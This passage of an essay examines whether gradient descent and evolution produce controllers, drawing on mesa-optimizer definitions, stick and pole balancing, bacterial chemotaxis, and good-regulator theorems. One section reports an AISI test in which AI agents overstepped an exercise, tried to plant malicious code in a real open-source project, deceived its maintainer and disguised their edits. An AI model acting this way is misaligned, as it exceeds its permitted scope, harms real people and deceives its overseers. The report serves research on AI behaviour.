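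Gradient descent therefore produced only part of this controller, and whoever connected the model to the heater and the thermometer supplied the rest. A system's influence also depends on its surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues note that a language model has far more influence if millions of people can use it than if only its developers can.

### Does a controller have to search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" and defined "optimizer" much more narrowly. Under its definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal algorithm, not its behavior. A chess program qualifies, but bottle caps, plants and,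 in general, image classifiers don't.

The missile doesn't qualify either if it steers by formula. Demski objected that a missile may have a model of the world and an explicit objective within that model. It lacks only the comparison of alternatives, which it may not need. For example, heating a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't require comparing different sequences of turning the heater on and off, because leaving it on until the water is warm enough works as well as any other sequence.

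The definition also depends on how a system reaches its answer, even when the answer is the same. Gradient descent approaches the minimum of (w − 3)² by trying many values of w. A program that sets the slope, 2(w − 3), to zero and solves the equation gets w = 3 without trying any other value.

In a reply to Demski, one of the paper's authors justified the narrow definition by arguing that a system that searches should behave more coherently on inputs very different from its training examples. It will still look for an output that scores well on its objective, while a controller without search seems more likely to stop working altogether. For example, a greenhouse network that simulates heating schedules can still compare them during a record frost, but one that has only learned which settings went with which past readings may produce nonsense.

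The author had little confidence in this argument and thought a system might behave coherently over a very wide range of inputs without searching. A thermostat does this in a small way, since it calls for heat at any temperature below its target, including ones its designers never tested. Search doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because the planning network's choice is only as good as its simulation, which may also be wrong in a frost.

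The author also acknowledged that a definition based purely on behaviour would be preferable, because a system's behaviour is what does the damage. The authors had tried to find one and failed. In a footnote to the paper, they say they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

Demski agreed that a controller without search seems more likely to behave incoherently in new situations, but also had little confidence in the argument. Demski's safety concern was that if researchers found a way to block internal search by limiting processing power, a controller like the missile could get past the limit because it uses hardly any. The missile shows that steering doesn't require search, but not whether training tends to favour search.

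### The definition that matters for Goodhart's law

Causal failure depends on whether a system's outputs change the variables that people measure. Demski's definition comes closest to this because it concerns the system's place in the world rather than its internals. It is slightly too broad, since it may include an image classifier whose labels all have consequences but don't change any of the photos.

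The other definitions leave out systems that can cause the failure. A timer has no feedback and a frozen policy may be unable to adapt, but either can run a heater that warms the thermometer and not the plants. Kenton and colleagues distinguish incidental influence from influence that a system adapts in order to achieve. Incidental influence is enough for causal failure, as with the windmills that slow the wind.

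Feedback and adaptation can make the failure worse. A timer switches the heater off after an hour, but a closed-loop controller keeps heating until the thermometer shows the target. If the company moves the heater away from the thermometer, a system that adapts may find another way to raise the reading. Adaptation matters even more for adversarial failure, in which an agent responds to how people use the proxy.

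A system with no actuators of its own can also change what people measure, as an oracle does when people follow its advice. Even the image classifier can have this effect. If a photo-sharing site promotes every picture the classifier labels "sunset", its users will start to upload more pictures of orange skies.

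## Cases in which gradient descent and evolution produce controllers

Gradient descent and evolution do produce controllers, including ones that meet the engineers' closed-loop definition. For gradient descent, we can check this by hand on a system with one number to control.

### Balancing a stick

A machine has to keep a stick balanced on its end. Let xₜ be the stick's lean in degrees at step t, uₜ the machine's push, and wₜ a random gust of wind with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The lean then follows this equation:

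xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ

Without a push, any lean grows by a fifth at each step. The candidates are feedback rules of the form uₜ = −kxₜ, where the gain, k, determines how hard the machine pushes back against a given lean. Under such a rule, the next lean is (1.2 − k)xₜ + wₜ. If the variance of the lean settles at some value V, then V must equal (1.2 − k)²V + 1, which gives:

V = 1 / (1 − (1.2 − k)²)

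The score is the variance V, and lower is better. The formula holds for gains between 0.2 and 2.2. Outside that range, the variance never settles to a fixed value. A gain of 0.5 gives a variance of 1.96, and a gain of 1.2 gives a variance of 1. This is the lowest any rule can achieve, because the push cancels all the lean the machine could predict and leaves only the effect of the latest gust.

Gradient descent uses the slope of V, which is −2(1.2 − k) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²)². At k = 0.5 this is −1.4 / 0.26, or about −5.4. A step of size 0.02 moves the gain from 0.5 to about 0.61, which lowers the variance to 1.54. After 20 steps the gain is about 1.0, and after 100 it is about 1.19.

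Random search, a cruder selection process, also finds a gain near 1.2. If we draw 100 gains at random between 0 and 2 and keep the one with the lowest variance, it is typically within about 0.01 of that value. The result is less exact if we score each gain on its own simulated run of 1,000 steps, because random differences in the gusts shift each score by about 4%. The selected gain may then be off by 0.1 or 0.2. This error is an example of regressional Goodhart, and it does little harm here, since a gain of 1.0 still keeps the variance at 1.04.

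Gradient descent and evolution only do arithmetic on the gain k, but a machine that uses the selected gain senses the stick's lean and acts on it at every step.

### When a fixed script does as well

Every candidate so far has been a feedback rule, so selection could not have produced anything else. The obvious alternative is a script, a list of pushes fixed in advance. A script can change the average lean, but it can't respond to a gust, so whatever the pushes are, the variance of the lean at each step is 1.44 times the previous variance, plus 1. If the stick starts upright, the variance is 1 after one step, 2.44 after two and about 85 after ten. The best script is to do nothing, since the average lean is already zero. Under that script, the stick typically leans about 9 degrees by step ten, compared with 1 degree under the best feedback rule.

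We can also let selection act on pushes that combine a script with feedback, uₜ = sₜ − kxₜ, where sₜ is the scripted part. The script doesn't affect the variance, so a gain of k = 1.2 still scores best, and selection in this case produces feedback even though a script was available.

The preference disappears if we remove the gusts and always start the stick at 5 degrees. A script that pushes by −6 once and then stops brings the stick upright in one step, because 1.2 × 5 − 6 = 0. So does the feedback rule with a gain of 1.2, and so does a mixture with a gain of 0.6 and a scripted push of −3. All three get the same perfect score, so which one the selector returns depends on its starting point or on chance.

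The candidates perform differently only in conditions that were not tested during selection. If the stick starts at 6 degrees, the script leaves it leaning by 1.2 degrees, and that error grows to 6.2 degrees by step ten. The feedback rule still brings the stick upright in one step. Whether selection favours feedback therefore depends partly on how much the trials vary.

### A theorem about gradient descent

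Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent finds the best feedback rule in a much larger family of problems. The state x and the action u are now lists of numbers, and the next state is Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices. The rule is u = −Kx, where K is a matrix of gains. Its cost is:

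C(K) = E[ Σₜ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ) ]

The matrices Q and R set how heavily error and effort are penalized, and E is an average over random starting states. Engineers call this problem the linear quadratic regulator because the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the penalties are quadratic. Control theorists already knew that no rule, however complicated, does better than the best rule of this form. They usually find it by solving an equation that contains A and B. Fazel and colleagues asked whether gradient descent on K would also find it.

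Gradient descent with a small enough fixed step brings the cost of a linear controller K arbitrarily close to the minimum under three assumptions. First, the matrices Q and R, which weight error and effort, must be positive definite, so that every nonzero error and every nonzero effort adds to the cost. Second, the initial K must have a finite cost, so it must already stabilize the system. Third, the starting state must vary in every direction, though continuing noise would also suffice. Each tenfold gain in accuracy adds at most a fixed number of steps to the bound on how many are needed.

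This was not obvious, because the problem isn't convex. In a convex problem, the cost at the point halfway between two candidates is never higher than the average of their costs, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Fazel and colleagues showed that with three or more state variables, two gain matrices can each have a finite cost while the matrix halfway between them has an infinite one. In a nonconvex problem like this, gradient descent could in principle get stuck before reaching the lowest cost.

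It doesn't get stuck because the cost satisfies an inequality known as gradient domination:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²

Here K* is the best gain matrix, ∇C(K) is the gradient and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. The left side is how far C(K) is above its minimum. Where the gradient is zero, the right side is zero, so K is optimal. The variance in the stick example satisfies the same kind of inequality with λ = 1/4. At a gain of 0.5, the variance is 0.96 above its minimum, which is less than a quarter of the squared slope, about 7.2.

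The inequality alone isn't enough, because the cost goes to infinity at the boundary between stable and unstable rules, and a long step could cross it. Much of the proof shows that, away from the boundary, the cost changes smoothly enough for short steps to be safe.

The stick also shows why the theorem needs a varied start. If the stick starts exactly upright and there are no gusts, it stays upright under every gain. The slope is then zero everywhere, so gradient descent leaves even a useless gain unchanged. The stick example breaks one of the assumptions because it has no penalty for effort. If a squared push is penalized as much as a squared lean, the best gain falls to about 0.79, but the best rule is still a feedback rule.

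Fazel and colleagues also proved a version for a designer who doesn't know A, B or the cost matrices and can only run simulations. The algorithm makes many small random changes to K, simulates each altered rule for a while and records its cost. It estimates the gradient by multiplying each change by the resulting cost and averaging the results. With enough simulations, the method very probably gets close to the best rule. This looks a lot like mutation and selection, and Fazel and colleagues note that "evolution strategies", a family of training methods, estimate gradients in a similar way.

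The theorem assumes that all the candidates are feedback rules and that the first one already keeps the system stable. Fazel and colleagues suspect that a local search may need the second assumption. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can turn a mediocre controller into the best one, but not that it will choose feedback over other kinds of rule. The comparison with scripts adds that point. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks that control complicated machines, though *Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the result to systems that are almost linear.

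### Feedback inside a bacterium

Evolution produced feedback control in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The cell swims in fairly straight runs, and between runs it tumbles and sets off in a new random direction. When receptors on its surface detect a rising nutrient level, they become less active and the cell tumbles less often, so runs towards food last longer than runs away from it.

This only works if receptor activity doesn't stay low, because a cell that kept swimming straight after reaching a richer area would soon leave it. Receptor activity drops when nutrients increase and then returns to its resting level, even if the nutrient level stays high. Biologists call this adaptation, though it happens within a cell's lifetime, unlike adaptation by natural selection. The return is very precise, and experiments by Alon and colleagues in the 1990s showed that it stays precise when the amounts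 of the proteins involved change dramatically.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, explained this with a standard tool of control engineering. In integral feedback, some quantity Q keeps a running total of past errors and pushes against them. Singhania and Tyson (2023), in *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*, give the general equation, which looks like this with the sign that suits the bacterium:

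dQ/dt = c(R* − R)

Here R is the activity, R* is its resting level and c is a rate. If the system settles, Q has stopped changing, so R must equal R*. This is true for any value of c and any signal strength.

For example, suppose the resting activity is 10 and a burst of nutrients lowers it to 6. At each step, Q rises by half of the remaining shortfall and raises the activity by the same amount, so the activity goes from 6 to 8, 9 and 9.5, and approaches 10. If a shortage of some protein halves the rate, the activity goes from 6 to 7 and then 7.75, and still approaches 10, but more slowly. A simpler controller that pushes in proportion to the current error can't bring the activity all the way back to 10, because without an error there would be no push. If its push equals the shortfall, the activity settles at 8, and if its push is three times the shortfall, at 9.

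The language model that kept adding heat to the cold greenhouse also used a form of integral feedback, since after each reading it added a new correction to all its earlier corrections.

The bacterium stores the running total in methyl groups, small chemical tags on its receptors. One enzyme adds tags at a constant rate, and another removes them only from active receptors. When nutrients make the receptors less active, removal slows while addition continues. The tags build up, making the receptors more active until removal matches addition again, which happens at only one level of activity.

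Barkai and Leibler described this mechanism in a 1997 model. Yi and colleagues showed that integral feedback is built into the model's structure, and argued that robust perfect adaptation always requires some form of it. They also identified four assumptions the model needs to adapt perfectly, including that the enzyme that adds tags always works at full capacity. As Singhania and Tyson note, relaxing any of these assumptions makes adaptation imperfect, so real cells probably adapt nearly perfectly at best.

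This loop controls the receptors, and a second loop runs through the water around the cell. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that each change of direction affects what the cell senses next. The two loops work together because a cell whose receptors reset can detect whether conditions are better now than a moment ago. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* suggests that sensing change may be the main function and perfect adaptation a consequence.

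The bacterium is strong evidence that evolution produces controllers, because nobody designed it. But no one watched its feedback evolve, and the finished mechanism doesn't show how selection produced it.

### Evolving adaptation in a simulation

François and Siggia (2008), in *A case study of evolutionary computation of biochemical adaptation*, ran the process on a computer. As Singhania and Tyson describe it, the simulation began with 50 small networks of proteins, which the program assembled from random reactions. One reaction in each network received an outside signal, and one protein served as the output. The program raised the signal from one constant level to another and gave each network this score:

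f = ΔR_max / (ΔR_ss + ε)

The numerator is the height of the output's peak above its old level. ΔR_ss is the difference between the old level and the level where the output settles, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.05, a network whose output rises by 0.5 and settles 0.2 above its old level scores 2. If the output returns all the way to its old level, the network scores 10. A network that ignores the signal scores zero.

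The program kept the 25 best networks and made 50 offspring from them. Mutations changed reaction rates, added or removed links between proteins, and sometimes made a different protein the output. After many generations, the simulation settled on two designs. In Rockefeller University's *Simulator allows scientists to predict evolution's next best move*, François and Siggia reported that the same series of mutations appeared each time they restarted the program. They concluded that evolution favours networks it can "learn" quickly from random mutations, so the design that is easiest to reach may evolve even if others would work as well.

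Henry, Hemery and François (2018) published a program, *φ-evo*, that reproduces the result on a laptop, usually within a couple of hundred generations and in under half an hour. More than half of the runs succeed.

Published accounts differ on whether the two designs that François and Siggia evolved in simulation use integral feedback. Artyukhin, Wu and Altschuler (2009), in *Only Two Ways to Achieve Perfection*, wrote that integral feedback governed both. Singhania and Tyson put neither in the class that they label integral feedback. They group one design with networks in which two opposite effects of the signal balance, and the other with networks in which two molecules bind and remove each other. The two accounts may be compatible, because a combination of several molecules can keep a running total of the error even if no single molecule does.

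Singhania and Tyson's own simulation makes the answer less clear. They evolved networks of three proteins, which could be wired in 729 ways, using a score much like the one above. All 28 of the highest-scoring wiring patterns contained an incoherent feedforward loop, in which the signal raises the output by one route and lowers it by a slower one. Networks with only a feedback loop could also score well, but when mutations could change the wiring, they tended to acquire a feedforward loop, and some then lost the feedback. Adding a feedforward loop to the best type of feedback network raised its score by 52% on average, while adding feedback to a feedforward network helped much less.

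A feedforward loop responds to a disturbance without measuring the output. Suppose a signal raises the output by 4 units through a fast route and lowers it by 4 through a slow one, so the output returns exactly to its old level. If some protein becomes scarce and the slow route lowers the output by only 3, the output stays 1 unit too high, and nothing corrects it. Integral feedback would remove that error.

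Two features of the simulation help explain why feedback did less well. Each protein drifts back towards a target level, so no protein could keep an exact running total, and the search could not find a perfect integrator. The program also tested each network on a single step in the signal and kept reaction rates fixed during the trial. A design that depends on a precise balance is at little disadvantage under those conditions, just as a script is at no disadvantage when the stick always starts at 5 degrees. In living bacteria, the amounts of protein vary, which gives feedback more of an advantage.

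### Evolving networks that balance poles

Researchers have also evolved neural networks to do a harder version of the stick problem. In pole balancing, a pole is hinged to a cart that can move along a short track. Every 0.02 seconds, a network receives the state of the cart and pole and outputs how hard to push the cart and in which direction. In *Robust Non-linear Control through Neuroevolution*, Gomez (2003) compared ways of training such networks. Each network's score was the number of steps before a pole fell too far or the cart ran off the track. The task counted as solved once a network lasted 100,000 steps, or more than half an hour of simulated time.

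Gomez's method evolves individual neurons in separate populations. The program picks a neuron from each population, assembles them into a network and tests it. Each neuron's score depends on how the networks that included it performed. Another method in the comparison evolves whole networks. A third, Q-learning, uses gradient descent to train a network to predict how well each possible push will turn out in the long run. The table shows the average number of balancing attempts each method needed.

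| Task | Evolving neurons | Evolving whole networks | Q-learning with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pole | 289 | 352 | 2,056 |
| One pole, speeds hidden | 589 | 724 | 11,331 |
| Two poles | 3,800 | 22,100 | 10,582 |
| Two poles, speeds hidden | 20,456 | 76,906 | No noticeable progress in about 12 hours |

Gradient descent and evolution both produced working controllers in the first three tasks. Gomez ran the tests in 2003 on a 600 MHz processor, so the figures don't show how the two methods compare today.

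The controllers also work differently. The evolved networks turn what they sense directly into a push, so they are feedback rules. At each step, the Q-learning system uses its prediction network to compare a range of possible pushes and carries out the one with the best forecast. Gomez programmed this small internal search, and gradient descent supplied only the predictions. Whether a controller for the same task uses search can therefore depend on what the designer builds around the network.

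When the speeds are hidden, a network needs memory, because a pole's angle alone doesn't show whether the pole is falling or recovering. Gomez gave the Q-learning system the previous position, angle and push as extra inputs. The evolved networks instead had connections that carried each neuron's last output into the next step, and evolution had to find weights that turned those outputs into useful information about motion.

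As with the protein networks, the designers had to make sure that a network couldn't score well by doing nothing. A pole that stands exactly upright in a simulation without disturbances stays there, so Gomez followed earlier researchers and set a minimum push of about 0.04 newtons. When the networks weren't given the speeds, some kept two poles up by swinging them back and forth, without working out the speeds at all. These networks were good controllers by the original score, but not the kind that their designers wanted. Gruau and colleagues had therefore added a reward for keeping the cart and the longer pole still.

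Gomez also used the method on a simulated rocket without fins. Fins keep a rocket pointing forwards without sensing anything, but they add weight and drag, so a rocket flies higher without them. Removing them also makes the rocket unstable, so it needs active steering. The evolved network kept the rocket pointing forwards by sensing and correcting its orientation.

### Language models that act

The controllers described so far work in simulations or inside cells, and most control only a few quantities. Gradient descent also trains language models, which people in 2026 run as agents that work on long tasks and affect the world outside the computer.

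A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, provides direct evidence of this. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff tested seven models in July 2026 on security exercises in simulated computer networks. The models worked on their own over many steps. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do.

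In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took actions aimed at real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used deception to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

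The agent's behaviour was part of a closed loop that included other people's responses. It proposed a change, read the replies and adjusted its next actions. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A fixed script could have posted the change but could not have reacted to the objections.

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident because the conditions were unlike those of a public release, and errors in the instructions sometimes led an agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise by the intended route. AISI also couldn't establish to what extent the agents thought the scenario was fictional. The test is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. But these limitations don't cast doubt on the feedback loop, since the project and the maintainer were real whatever the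 agent believed.

The incident also changed the conditions for later test runs. One agent left public messages and accounts on the internet, and agents in those runs found and used them.

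## When selection favours a controller, and of what kind

Selection favoured feedback for the stick when there were gusts, but without them a script scored just as well. Variation in the trials is one of five conditions that favour a closed-loop controller. Only the first is strictly necessary. If one of the others fails, a selector may still produce a controller, but selection favours one less strongly.

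### Five conditions

Selection can produce a controller only if the candidates include systems whose outputs depend on their inputs. If engineers search only over the shapes of a rocket's fins, they can't get a closed-loop controller, however long the search runs. Gomez got active steering for a finless rocket because the candidates were networks with sensors.

The selector should also score candidates while they run in a loop, so that each output affects the next input. Suppose developers train a rule to copy an expert's recorded pushes on the stick, and the expert uses the best gain, 1.2. Rules with gains of 0.19 and 0.21 both copy the expert poorly and score almost the same, with mean squared errors of 1.02 and 0.98. In a loop, the first lets the lean grow without limit, while the second keeps it to about 7 degrees. Copying can still produce a good controller, since a perfect copy of the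 expert is one, but the score does little to favour candidates that recover from their own mistakes.

Selection favours a controller only when disturbances vary in ways that change the best action. A robot arm that welds the same seam on identical parts can replay a recorded movement. The recording still works if the parts vary in colour, but it misses the seam if they arrive a few millimetres out of place. In that case, an arm that can sense each part's position does better.

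Even then, a table of stored answers may be small enough to compete with a general rule. The post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a spectrum from "glorified look-up tables", fixed during training, to agents that model their environment and adapt. Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a program can store a perfect reply to each. Such a table still responds to its opponent's moves, but selection does not favour replacing it with anything more general. Tables grow quickly as tasks get longer. If a disturbance takes one of two values at each step, 20 steps allow about a million sequences, whereas the rule for the stick needs only one number.

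Finally, small improvements have to lead to the controller. Suppose a sensor and a valve each lower an organism's fitness by 1 point but together provide a benefit of 10. A selector that accepts only improvements rejects whichever part appears first, so it never acquires both. Simulated annealing could, since it sometimes accepts changes that lower fitness.

Gradient descent has a similar problem. Suppose a network multiplies a sensor reading by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂, and the best response needs a product of 1. With a loss of (w₁w₂ − 1)², the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both start at zero, both slopes are zero and the weights never change. If both start at 0.1, both grow. This is one reason developers start training from random weights.

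### The good regulator theorem and its repair

These conditions are rules of thumb. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, has proposed looking for "selection theorems", which would be proven results about the kinds of agent that selection favours in a broad class of environments. Such a theorem might show, for example, what form an agent's goals take or whether it needs a model of the world.

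The Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet, is a simple example. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each bet, and a win pays as much as the stake. Staking 20% of one's money each time gives the fastest long-run growth, about 2% per bet. A gambler who stakes everything each time has a higher average result, but after ten bets has a 0.6% chance of having about a thousand times the starting money and a 99.4% chance of having nothing. If gamblers drop out when their money runs out, those who bet roughly as the criterion recommends will eventually hold most of the money, whether or not they know the rule.

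The best-known theorem about controllers comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They claimed that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. Their proof supports only a weaker result, which Wentworth reconstructs in his 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*.

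In Conant and Ashby's setup, a regulator sees the state of a system, S, and chooses a response, R. S and R together determine an outcome, and the best regulator makes that outcome as predictable as possible. A regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in ways that lead to different outcomes could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. Any remaining randomness doesn't affect the outcome, so Conant and Ashby remove it as needless complexity. R is then a fixed function of S, which is all that "model" means in the proof.

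By this standard, even a regulator that ignores the system can count as a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the function could assign the same action to every state. For example, if a greenhouse is always warm enough without heating, a heater that never turns on would count as a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so it doesn't have to infer the state.

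Wentworth's repaired theorem gives the regulator a reason to remember something. The regulator first receives some data, X, about the state of the system. It stores a summary, M, and discards the rest. It then receives more data, Y, which determines the task it faces, and it chooses its response from M and Y. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, in the sense of maximizing expected utility.
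- The information arrives in at least two parts, and the regulator has to keep what it needs from the first part until it decides.
- M contains as little information as possible without making any decision worse.
- The tasks are varied enough. If two values of X imply different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one value of Y makes different responses best for them.

Under these conditions, M must be equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's states given X. M can use any code, but it must distinguish two values of X exactly when they give different distributions.

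Suppose a network controls the heating in a greenhouse, and evening readings give it the probability of frost, p. In the morning it receives the cost of heating, c, as a fraction of the crop's value. Frost kills an unheated crop, so the best decision is to heat whenever p is greater than c. If the cost is always 0.5, the network only has to store whether p was above or below 0.5. If the cost can be anything between 0 and 1, it has to store p itself, because a memory that treated probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 alike would lead to a mistake when the cost was 0.35. A minimal memory doesn't record which reading produced p, so it would be the same for a clear sky and a falling thermometer if both implied a probability of 0.3.

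The third assumption is hard to meet in practice. Training usually doesn't directly penalize a large network for each piece of information it carries, so the network may keep much more than this distribution. Without this assumption, the conclusion is weaker: an optimal regulator must store at least the distinctions that its later tasks require.

### Agents that are competent at many goals

Richens and colleagues dropped the need for minimal memory and perfect decisions. Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent has at least two actions, sees the state exactly and doesn't choose at random.

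A goal in this setting is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate each transition probability, P, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the true probability is 0.5. If the agent is optimal for goals with 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. If it succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent, the error is still at most 0.14. An optimal agent has to handle goals with 5,001 subgoals before the bound falls to 0.01. An agent that is competent at long tasks must therefore have accurate information about the world, even if it often fails.

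The proof extracts this information through bets. Suppose turning on a heater in a cold room warms it 70% of the time. The agent's goal is to turn the heater on in a cold room ten times and have the room warm either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these two outcomes. With k = 6, the chance that the room warms at most six times is 35%, so an optimal agent bets on more than six. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it bets on at most seven. The switch at k = 7 lets us infer from the agent's choices alone that the probability is about 0.7.

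Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, giving some longer records than others, and repeated the experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. But the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle. The theorem's conclusion may therefore hold even when its assumption fails, at least in small environments.

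The theorem doesn't apply to every controller. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that only needs to reach its goal on the next step can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover a homing missile, which can pursue only one goal.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much information about its environment a controller with a single goal must contain. They found that an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the environment learns s × log₂ m bits about it from seeing a policy that is optimal for one reward, where s is the number of states and m is the number of actions. This holds for any reward that is higher in some states than in others. For 20 states and 5 actions, the result is about 46 bits. A full description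 of the same environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so a good controller for one goal can contain very little information about its environment.

### Randomness, hidden states and memory

Several papers in 2026 relaxed the assumptions behind the world-model theorem. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. A stochastic agent can divide its choices between options, so they give a less precise estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. Cifuentes also showed that, for deterministic agents, choices between two sequences of subgoals are enough to recover these probabilities.

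The extension to hidden states is less convincing as an account of what agents know. In the proof, the best policy makes one informed bet and then moves at random until the required events have happened. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result changes if the goals refer to observations. With such goals, an agent could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities if every state looked the same. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav avoid part of this problem by assuming that the environment can restart, which lets them test the agent repeatedly from similar situations. They recover a model of what the agent will observe, but not of the hidden states.

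Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also uses bets and assumes only that an agent does well on average. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the agent bets on it 90% of the time and against it 10% of the time. The agent wins 74% of its bets. Always betting on the event would win 80%, so the agent's loss is 7.5% of the achievable success rate. A low average loss therefore limits how often an agent can bet the wrong way when the odds are clear. It hardly limits wrong bets on events close to a coin flip, because those bets barely lower the agent's success rate.

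The same reasoning applies to the memory of an agent that can't see everything. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite confident bets, an agent whose memory is the same after both must lose at least one bet. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. Suppose a network controls many greenhouses, and the same switch turns on a heater in some and a cooler in others. A reading of 14 degrees calls for opposite actions in the two kinds. Any network that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that tells them apart, such as what happened the last time it used the switch.

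Yamin and colleagues emphasize that this memory need not contain a full model of the greenhouse. It must encode whether the switch heats or cools, but not by how much, if the amount doesn't affect the network's decision. To recover more detailed dynamics, they have to assume that the memory also supports accurate predictions for a rich set of additional goals.

Nayebi's theorems depend explicitly on how the agent is tested. They exclude evaluations in which one outcome is almost always right, because an agent could do well on those by giving the same answer every time. Similarly, if the parts never move, the welding robot's good score is no evidence that it can sense their position.

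### What the theorems leave open

All these theorems assume a system that already performs well, so they don't show whether a particular selector will find one. If gradient descent produces an agent that is competent at many long goals, that agent's policy must contain information about its environment. The theorem doesn't apply if gradient descent gets stuck and the agent performs badly. In Gomez's hardest pole-balancing task, evolution found working controllers and Q-learning didn't, which nobody could have predicted from a theorem about good pole balancers.

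The theorems are therefore most useful after training, when a developer who sees an agent complete long and varied tasks can infer that it contains a good deal of information about the world. Before training, developers have to rely on the five conditions instead, especially the last one.

Some philosophers and theorists also object to calling this information a model. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the good regulator theorem and a related principle in control engineering define "internal model" so loosely that the term applies to systems that don't use one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept a similar point and build on it, proving that whenever an agent keeps conditions within an acceptable range, such as a room between 19 and 25 °C, an observer can interpret the agent's internal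 states as beliefs that change with its sensor readings. But the interpretation depends on the observer's choices, and the beliefs may be trivial.

The objection is weaker against Richens and colleagues. They define a world model as an estimate of the real transition probabilities with limited error, so a constant policy doesn't qualify, and an outsider can check the estimate against the world. They also note that their theorem proves that the information is present in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

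### Reasons to expect search, and reasons not to

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the information a system has from the computation it performs. Two greenhouse networks could choose the same heating schedule in every situation even if only one of them compares simulated schedules. We could then infer the same transition probabilities from either network's choices, so a theorem about those choices can't establish which network makes the comparison.

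Hubinger and colleagues, who restricted the word "optimizer" to systems that search internally, gave two main reasons to expect training to produce such systems. One is the diversity of the task. Suppose training has a fixed amount of optimization, P, to spend. It can spend x on building a good search procedure, which helps by an amount f(x) in every situation. The rest goes into specific responses, divided among N kinds of situation. The total help in each situation is then:

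(P − x)/N + f(x)

For example, suppose P = 100 and f(x) = √x. With 5 kinds of situation, the best value of x is about 6, so training puts almost all of P into specific responses. With 1,000 kinds, the best value is 100, so all of P goes into search.

The other reason is compression, since a short procedure that tries out moves and keeps the best can replace a very long list of separate responses. If training favours simple solutions, it may therefore favour search. Hubinger and colleagues recognized that a limit on computing time would work against search.

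Critics have built on this last point. People like short programs because they have to write and understand them, and they often don't mind if the computer does more work. In an extreme case, a program that sorts ten cards by shuffling them until they are in order takes only a line or two to describe, but needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average. With gradient descent, by contrast, developers fix in advance the size of the network and the amount of computation it does in one pass. A shorter procedure doesn't make the network smaller, and computation used to evaluate bad options is not available for improving a direct response.

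Looking ahead can take a lot of computation. With about 30 legal moves in each chess position, looking at every sequence of three moves means evaluating 27,000 positions. A network with 50 layers can do many calculations at once, but only 50 one after another. On this view, training is more likely to produce a large collection of heuristics, which is more like a complicated thermostat than a chess program.

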